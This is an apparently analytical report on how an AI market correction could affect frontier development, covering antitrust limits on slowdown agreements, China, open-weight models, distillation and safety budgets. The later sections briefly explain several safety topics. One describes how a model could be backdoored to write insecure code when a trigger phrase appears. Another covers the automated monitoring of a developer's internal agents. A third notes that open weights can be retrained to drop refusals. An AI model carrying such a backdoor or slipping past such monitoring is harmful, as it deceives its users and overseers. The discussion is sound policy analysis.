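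In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the assumption that safety never helps a team to win. He describes a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract recruits and customers, and rivals then copy the practices. He says rivals become more interested in a practice after a few candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This effect would probably weaken in a correction, because researchers who fear for their jobs can't be as choosy about employers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also drawing other companies into a race to build superintelligence, and that even its own standards are inadequate.

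### Whether the survivors could agree on limits

Three companies need only three two-way agreements to cover every pair, while five need ten. A small group can also more easily notice when a member breaks an agreement. But competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on how fast to improve their products, however few there are.

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case rests on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. A colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.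 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) reports the consumers' claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. They do not argue that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, with little success so far. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt in Congress. The Trump administration dismissed a broader request from the companies, as the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and an exemption.

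Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition. Another pointed to a Supreme Court ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, which arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

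A correction would make an agreement between AI companies to slow down look more suspicious. If data centres stood half empty and prices were falling, the companies would profit from slowing down together, and a court would find it harder to believe that they were doing it for safety. A merged company could slow its own work without such an agreement. Competition law could therefore favour a merger, which it might permit if one company was failing, over a limited agreement between companies that stayed independent.

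Mergers would also concentrate power, leaving two or three companies to decide how fast AI advanced and who could use the best models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei's proposals, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The White House accord of September 2026 left the companies largely to regulate themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Companies short of revenue would have a stronger incentive to develop AI quickly than to regulate themselves.

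### An unplanned slowdown and a deliberate one

Many people in the industry want AI to advance more slowly, though not through a crash. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and legal means to slow down together.

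Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

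Anthropic committed to the first step. In the November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit how quickly AI systems can improve their successors. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has started with small delays. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The newspaper attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic still announced these measures a week after its shares dipped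 below their offer price, so a modest fall in the market did not stop it. A company that needed new money within months might decide differently.

If time horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, a six-week delay leaves a developer's best model with a horizon about 23% shorter than it would otherwise have had on the same date. A 14-day delay shortens it by 8%, and a delay of 60 to 90 days by 32–43%. These figures overstate the effect of a waiting period, because people and older models keep working during it. A deep correction could slow progress far more than these delays. If research compute stopped growing and time horizons grew at only a seventh to a third of their usual rate, as estimated earlier, each doubling would take 11 to 25 months.

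But the time gained in a crash would be less useful. Amodei says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, whereas current models offer plenty of material for safety research. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its delay to move more than 100 people to safety work, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that is laying people off cannot easily do the same.

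A crash would also give developers that could no longer afford enough researchers a strong reason to replace them with AI systems that speed up AI research, which are the systems that mainly worry the employees and Amodei. The slowdown would start with the companies that had the most debt, whatever the risks of their models, and no evaluator would decide when it was safe to speed up again. Once investors returned, developers might have cheap chips and a backlog of untested ideas, and progress could jump.

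### Whether a crash would help China

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain from an American crash. In its scenario, American companies shrink, raise their prices and turn to defence contracts. Chinese developers can draw on state money as well as private capital, and they offer cheaper models that are easier to adopt. They take over markets the Americans have left, particularly in poorer countries, as Chinese companies did with mobile phones and solar power. Customers who have built these models into their infrastructure then find it expensive to switch back.

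The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chatham House assumed that capabilities were reaching a plateau, but they have not plateaued. Technology shares fell much further in China than in the United States, so Chinese investors were not insulated from the market's fall. State support did hold up, as Chatham House expected.

China also has much less compute. TrendForce expected nine large cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026. The four largest American ones account for at least $720 billion of that, which leaves at most $237 billion for the four Chinese companies in the group. If American purchases fell to $390 billion a year, as in the halving case, and Chinese purchases held steady, the American lead in yearly spending would narrow to about 1.6 to 1, from at least 3 to 1. The United States would still be adding computing equipment faster, and its export controls limit which chips Chinese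 companies can buy. Chatham House thinks Washington might tighten those controls after a crash, but notes that smuggling weakens them and that they encourage China to develop its own chips.

China is therefore more likely to gain customers than to take the technical lead. Even the gain in customers is uncertain, because a glut of data centres would cut the rent American developers pay for compute, which could let those that survive lower their prices. Chinese developers that learn from American models would also have less to copy if American progress slowed.

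A narrower lead could still make it harder to win support for a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei, answering the objection that China would overtake a cautious America, says the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. American politicians might accept that argument while their companies spend three times as much as Chinese ones, and reject it after a crash. But a weaker Chinese industry might make Beijing more willing to negotiate. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

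### Who would control a rescued developer

Some developers have unusual rules about who controls them, meant to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety. Fortune described Anthropic's rules in October 2026, after the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else.

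An ordinary sale of new shares would leave this structure intact, since public shareholders have almost no control however many shares they buy. The trust has no end date, but the company can amend the trust's powers, so a rescuer with more bargaining power could demand an amendment before providing money. The founders' votes would protect the trust only as long as the founders preferred keeping it to accepting the rescue. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could demand new owners and new rules.

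A buyer could also avoid the structure by hiring the founders and researchers. The founders' special vote ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, so the departure of five of the seven would be enough to end it. The trust would still elect most of the board, but the board might be overseeing a company that had licensed out its models and lost its researchers. OpenAI came close to something like this in November 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow, most of the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned as CEO within days.

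Anthropic does not need a rescue, and its cash protects it more than its legal structure does. The rules in such a structure would matter most at a developer that was running out of money, but the people meant to enforce them there would have the least power to refuse an offer.

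## Open-weight models when money is short

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or modify it. Training one costs millions of dollars, and the developer earns nothing from downloads. A correction would make companies less able to afford to release these models and customers more eager to use them. Developers who publish the weights may still leave out other information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

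### Why a company gives away a costly model

A free model can increase sales of something else. Amazon, for example, published an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, and Amazon also rents out the computers that run such models. Suppose Ergo cost $200 million to develop and Amazon keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of cloud sales. Ergo then pays for itself if it brings in $1 billion of extra cloud sales, about half a percent of the cloud division's annual sales. Other cloud companies can run Ergo too, so Amazon benefits most if its own machines run it more cheaply. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon designed the model together with one of its own chips.

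A free model also puts pressure on competitors' prices. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A closed developer, which sells access but keeps its weights secret, then has to cut its price or offer something clearly better. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that models will become interchangeable goods, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' margins. Meta can tolerate that because it earns its money from advertising.

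Some companies use free models to win users who will pay later. Meta's licence for its latest open-weight model requires a separate agreement from any company with revenue above $20 million a month. Lambert (2026) explains in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that other developers set similar limits so they can claim a share of the revenue when large companies resell access to their models. Publishing may also help with recruitment, since many researchers want others to use and build on their work, though pay probably matters more.

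Governments and companies also treat open-weight models as a matter of national influence. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said most of the world's AI would run on open models and that those models should be American. A week earlier, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code.

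### The strongest open-weight models and how far they trail

Chinese companies dominated open-weight releases for most of 2026. Lambert judged in October that more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best from the West if not for two new American ones. The table shows some of the leading models, with one closed model for comparison. The scores, from Amazon (2026), are the percentage of programming tasks that each model solved on its first attempt. DeepSWE is a public benchmark. Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of its training data.

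| Model | Developer | Main source of money | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Investors | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | Cloud and retail sales | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Investors | 69.5% | 44.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Investors | 59.1% | 39.4% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | Advertising | 56.6% | 28.1% |
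| Beam | Reflection, US | Investors | 42.0% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | Sales and shareholders | 71.3% | 85.3% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 by about 7 percentage points on the public benchmark but trails it by about 27 on the private tasks. A likely reason is that developers train their models on problems similar to those in public tests. Amazon had an interest in the result, and tasks from its own businesses may favour its own model, but that would not explain why Kimi does so much worse relative to Opus on the private tasks. The gap is even wider on Amazon's longest private tasks, where Ergo solved 20.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%.

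Many analysts measure the gap between open and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a combined index and finds the date when a public closed model first matched it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

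| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, best open model | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open model | December 2026 | 6 months |

The figures disagree partly because they cover different skills. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects that a single number doesn't show which capabilities open models have matched, and he expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up". Mozilla fitted METR's data and found that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, suggesting that open models would soon catch up. But METR's November results show the time horizons of the best public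 models doubling every 3.6 months, so open models have probably lost that advantage.

### Fewer and later training runs

The final training run of an open-weight model can be cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. At the chip speed and $2 hourly rent assumed earlier, the two runs would have cost about $8 million and $92 million. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A developer could lose much of its funding and still afford a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, although it would also have to pay for staff and experiments.

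Start-ups that depend on investors would probably cut back most. There were signs of strain before the autumn sell-off. On August 16, the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output token prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. Amazon and Meta can easily afford to keep publishing, but a free model brings in no direct revenue, so shareholders who want savings may see it as an obvious thing to cut. Funding from the Chinese government or from public projects like the Swiss one depends less on markets.

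If developers released open models less often, the gap measured in days would widen, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind 29 days later. If every new open model started 64 days behind, the gap would average about 124 days with a release every four months and about 184 days with one every eight months. The gap in days would widen even if closed models also stopped improving, so the difference in scores would be a better measure in a slump. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points in early December and Fable 5.2 had 368.

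### Publishing or keeping: Meta's choices

In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, which trailed the best closed models by 71 days. A year later Meta reorganised its AI work, and in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as an online service. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model, under a permissive licence. In early September it would not say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). About a week later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models without releasing them.

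On October 12 Meta launched Muse Wonder, its first model to compete with the best from OpenAI and Google, but did not publish the weights. Three days later it published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Wang said that "because of both safety and capabilities" Meta would generally not publish its most powerful models. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta published a model that two of its newer ones had already replaced.

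Wang's two reasons led to the same decision, so we can't tell from Meta's behaviour which one mattered more. But the pattern fits a commercial explanation. A company loses little by publishing a model that few people want to buy, and it gains attention. Once it has a model customers will pay for, publishing that model means giving up sales.

A correction would strengthen both incentives. Developers falling behind would have more reason to publish their models, and those in urgent need of revenue would have more reason to keep their best models closed. Many companies might settle on Meta's policy of selling the best model and publishing an older one under a licence that charges large users. Lambert doubts such licences work well, because their terms are untested in court and many users will ignore them.

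If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would probably try to sell its model weights rather than release them, because a buyer would pay much less for weights that anyone could download. Former employees might still leak them, especially if the company had cut its security staff.

### Cheap chips and customers short of cash

If investors had overbuilt, chip rents would fall after a crash, and outsiders could adapt open models more cheaply. An organisation that uses 1,000 chips for a week to retrain a model on its own data pays about $336,000 at $2 per chip per hour, and would pay $168,000 if rents halved. Some people do not need to rent chips at all. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two high-end desktop computers.

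Cheaper chips would remove only some of the obstacles to using open models. In a survey of developers that Mozilla published, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, named by 27%. But developers who had given up on open models mostly blamed operational problems, not cost. Open models reached working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools. A company that has just laid off engineers would find these problems harder to solve.

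The price difference would still tempt customers with shrinking budgets. On September 1, according to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. In a comparison more favourable to open models, one was two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. If a customer spends $10 million a year on a closed model and moves 40% of its work to an open one at 30% of the price, its bill falls to $7.2 million. The closed developer loses $4 million of revenue that it would otherwise have put towards its next model.

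Customers could switch to open models quickly, because half of the developers in the survey already use both open and closed models. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The OpenRouter ranking overstates the open share of the whole market, since it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

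Closed developers would keep some of their business. The private tests suggest that open models can replace closed ones for routine work long before they can do the longest and hardest tasks. Open developers also have costs to cover, and could raise their prices as DeepSeek did. But once a company publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, other hosts can keep offering it, so the company cannot charge much more than they do.

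### Distillation

Open developers may follow closed ones so quickly partly because of distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to predict the answers. The new model learns problem-solving methods that its developer would otherwise have had to discover through experiments. Collecting a million answers of 5,000 tokens each from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $200,000 at its listed price of $40 per million output tokens. Developers also distil their own models, as Meta did to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark.

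On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from other companies' models "at an industrial scale" without permission. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, the agencies said the companies had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies alleged that the companies sent requests through several routes to get around access restrictions, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developer teams.

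China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

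The two governments are partly talking about different things. Distillation is an ordinary method, as China says, but American developers' terms of use can forbid customers to use it to build a competing model. The evidence also does not show how much Chinese developers depend on it. Anthropic separately accused seven laboratories in China of campaigns against Claude, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

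The more open developers rely on distillation, the more a slowdown at closed companies would slow them too. A simple model shows how. If open models reach each closed score after a delay of *L* years, and closed models gain *v* points a year, then

gap in points = v × L

Epoch AI's figures, an 8-point gap between open and closed models and a four-month delay, imply that closed models were gaining about 24 points a year. If a correction cut that to 6 points a year and the delay stayed the same, the gap would shrink to 2 points. Open models would slow to the same rate four months after the closed ones. They would appear to be catching up while improving at only a quarter of their previous speed. Customers would have less reason to pay for a closed model that was only 2 points better.

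The delay could change. A closed developer could lengthen it by limiting access to its best models to stop others from copying them. A developer desperate for sales might check its customers less carefully, which could shorten it. Chinese developers that do much of their own research could also keep improving during an American slump, and might overtake companies that had stopped investing.

### Published weights and safety

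A company that offers a model only as an online service can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of these things to the copies. Anyone with a copy can train the model on examples of obeying requests it used to refuse, and can run it without any separate filter. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, and says the model met Meta's thresholds for release. It also recommends that users add further safeguards. Tests of the published version are weak evidence of how a deliberately altered version would behave.

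Hacking is the best-documented danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. Firefox's developers publish a security fix in the browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into attacks that needed only one click by the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking and finds that closed models reached its level 6–7 months earlier.

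This delay gives defenders time to use closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. A correction that reduced open releases would lengthen that time, provided defenders could still afford to use it. But GLM-5.3 would remain available, and lower chip rents would make each attack cheaper. A slump would not keep existing capabilities scarce for long either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that models small enough for a consumer's computer match the best closed models within a year.

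Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, change parts of it and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. Users of an online service usually see only its answers, and the company can alter or retire the model during a study. Open weights would be more useful in a crash, because closed developers might cut their programmes for outside researchers while universities could rent chips cheaply. Without the training data, however, researchers often cannot trace a dangerous behaviour to its source.

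Published weights also make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it after the developer goes bankrupt, while one that buys a closed service might have to find another supplier within weeks. If mergers left only two or three companies, competition from open models would also limit what they could charge. But once a model's developer is gone, nobody is left to fix its flaws, and hospitals might run an ageing version for years because they could not afford to replace it.

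Many customers would also go from depending on American companies to depending on Chinese ones. Chatham House warns that the spread of Chinese AI after a crash could bring espionage, backdoors and kill switches. Espionage and kill switches are mainly risks of online services, since a customer who runs the weights on a computer without an internet connection sends no data to the developer and cannot be cut off. A backdoor is harder to rule out, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor unless they happened to include the phrase.

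## What happens to safety budgets

Safety work covers the research, testing, monitoring and safeguards meant to prevent harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. A developer that is short of money can stop some of this work without losing customers that year, because the harm it prevents may come later or fall on people who aren't customers. Outsiders know little about how much developers spend on safety, so they might not notice a cut.

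### What Anthropic's 6% covers

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety research took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company did not count work as safety research if it also improved capability. It also left out the compute for its safety classifiers, which check requests and answers for misuse. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative, though a single week may not be typical of the year.

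Safety work made up about 12% of the research that AI systems led, according to IT之家 and to 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the same figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12% as the share of all research compute that AI-led work used. If 12% is the safety share, AI-led work used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed the 6% that Anthropic estimated for all safety work.

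Compute is also an incomplete measure of safety effort. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. If 20 researchers study a finished model on 200 chips at $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $3.5 million a year, while salaries of $500,000 each cost $10 million. A developer could double that team and hardly change the share of its compute that goes to safety.

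Safety research accounts for an even smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how a developer should divide its chips, uses the company's accounts to estimate that serving paying customers took at most 27–38% of its compute spending. If research took all the rest, safety research took about 4% of the total.

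A percentage from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be comparable to Anthropic's only if the company distinguished safety work from capability work in the same way. 박정환 notes that outsiders previously had no way to check how much any leading developer put into safety research. Even Anthropic's figures depend on how it classifies its own work.

### Promises kept and broken

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team responsible for this work. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never delivered the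 promised share.

OpenAI had enough investors at the time, but its safety team lost out to other users of the same chips. This can happen as easily in a boom as in a slump. A slump could reduce the competition for chips if departing customers left some idle.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety team's share of compute would have shrunk, because the promise covered only the compute secured by mid-2023 and OpenAI's compute spending has since grown about threefold a year. If the team had received a fifth of the 2023 capacity every year, then by mid-2026, after three years of threefold growth, it would have had 0.2 / 27, or 0.7%, of the compute the company was using.

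In an April 2026 update to its safety plans, Anthropic reported that it had launched the ambitious "moonshot" safety projects it had planned, and that it had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for each. Outsiders can check a promise to launch a project more easily than a promised percentage, but a company can keep its promise to launch a project and later halve the project's staff.

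Anthropic also separates the plans it expects to carry out "regardless of what any other company does" from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues partly that responsible developers could lose the ability to do safety research if they did so alone. A company in financial trouble could use the same argument to justify releasing a model early, since the sales would pay for the researchers.

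### Who needs the work

| Kind of safety work | Who needs it soon | Likely treatment when money is short |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block misuse | Customers and regulators | Keep, perhaps with cheaper classifiers |
| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | The company itself | Keep, with fewer human reviewers |
| Testing before release | Customers, governments and the company's lawyers | Keep, but shorten |
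| Research on controlling future models | Nobody who pays for it now | Cut or postpone |

Safeguards protect sales, and some also meet legal duties, while monitoring protects the company from its own software. According to 박정환, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. IT之家 reports that an automatic system checked more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most urgent. A developer that replaced laid-off staff with agents would have more activity to check and fewer people to review what the system flagged.

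Earlier layoffs followed a similar pattern. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles, while cutting 10,000 jobs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, partly with borrowed money. Australia's online safety regulator later found that the company's trust and safety staff, including contractors, had fallen by 30%, and that the number of trust and safety engineers, who could improve the safeguards, had fallen by 80%.

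Company research spending as a whole is less fragile. American businesses cut their spending on research and development by only about 4% between 2008 and 2010, in the worst recession since the 1930s, according to the National Science Foundation. Skilled teams are hard to rebuild, so managers hesitate to break them up.

Access to credit makes a large difference, however. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion et al., 2012) covers 13,000 French companies from 1993 to 2004. Companies that could borrow easily put a larger share of their investment into research in bad years. At companies that could not, that share fell sharply in recessions and did not rise by as much in good years. If AI developers behave the same way, safety research would be better protected at Google DeepMind than at a developer that depends on new investors. But the study covers research in general,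 and safety research brings in less revenue than most.

Safety research may also lose more funding than its share of compute suggests, because salaries are easier to cut than chip contracts. If a company cuts payroll by 30% and leaves other spending unchanged, a safety team that spends three quarters of its budget on people loses 22.5% of that budget, while a capability team that spends a quarter on people loses 7.5%.

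On the other hand, research with no obvious customer sometimes becomes very profitable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. A manager who remembers this might protect a safety team, but the projects most likely to survive would be those that also make models more useful. Anthropic's 6% figure excludes such projects.

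### Half the compute, three safety shares

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. If research takes 60% of that, as it did in 2025, research compute costs $24 billion, and a 6% share of it for safety costs $1.44 billion. The table shows what happens if spending on research compute then halves.

| | Research compute | Safety compute | Change in safety compute | Other research compute |
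|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 6% share | $24bn | $1.44bn | | $22.56bn |
| After, 4% share | $12bn | $0.48bn | down 67% | $11.52bn |
| After, 6% share | $12bn | $0.72bn | down 50% | $11.28bn |
| After, 12% share | $12bn | $1.44bn | none | $10.56bn |

If a developer's total budget halved, keeping safety's share at 6% would cut its safety research in half, though the developer could still say that it had protected safety. A developer that doubled the share could truthfully announce that it had made safety a higher priority, but it would be doing no more safety research than before.

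Whether the share or the amount matters more depends on how much capability research slows. In Gan's model, its pace rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving the compute makes progress 29% slower. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation that gives almost the same result:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

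Halving the compute alone slows progress by 27%. If the company also loses 30% of its research labour, the total slowdown is 40%. These are the immediate effects, and progress would slow further as new ideas became harder to find.

Gan represents danger in a way that makes the trade-off precise:

danger per month = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from running models at their current capability for another month, and *k* is the danger from each further gain in capability. *S* is accumulated knowledge from safety research, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves all later danger. If safety research gets 5% of all compute, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so halving the danger takes about eight months.

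Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount. On that assumption, a company that halved its compute for both safety and capabilities would learn about safety as fast as before while its capabilities grew more slowly, so a crash would always look good for safety. A more cautious assumption is that learning depends on the amount. The next table combines this assumption with Gan's square-root returns and shows the safety knowledge gained for each step in capability, where 100 is the level before the cut.

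| Safety share after the halving | Pace of capability research | Knowledge per step if all learning needs compute | Knowledge per step if half of it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 71 | 81 | 110 |
| 6% | 71 | 100 | 121 |
| 12% | 68 | 146 | 146 |

If all safety learning needs compute, the amount learned per step of capability depends only on the ratio of safety compute to other research compute, because both kinds of research slow by the same rule. A developer that keeps its safety share at 6% then knows as much about safety at each level of capability as it would have without the crash, though it reaches each level later. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, in which case even a developer that cuts its share to 4% learns more per step than it would have without the crash. But some of that learning comes from people studying models in use, and if the company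 has laid those people off, the pessimistic column is closer to the truth.

The amount spent on safety still matters for dangers from models that already exist. Models in use can cause harm every month, and hackers can keep using open-weight models whatever happens to their developers' budgets. With the safety share at 4%, the time needed to halve the danger rises from eight months to ten if half of learning needs no compute, and to fourteen if all of it needs compute.

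Some experiments also have a minimum size. To find out whether a new training method makes a frontier model more honest, researchers may need to train one model with the method and one without. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a budget of $1.44 billion pays for ten runs a year, and $480 million pays for three.

Gan finds that developers should do more safety research early, because the knowledge it produces reduces all later danger. In the model's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it at the start, lowers the chance to 51%. These percentages follow from the risk judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan does not present them as estimates. But the argument for early research doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If AI progress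 jumps when investors return, safety research done during the slump will reduce more of the danger than the same research done after it.

A slump might also provide cheap compute for safety research. Gan quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers. Anthropic buys most of this compute through multi-year commitments. If customers left, a developer would still owe rent on the chips and could run safety experiments on them for little extra cost. It could also use them for capability research, or sublet them if anyone wanted them.

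### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

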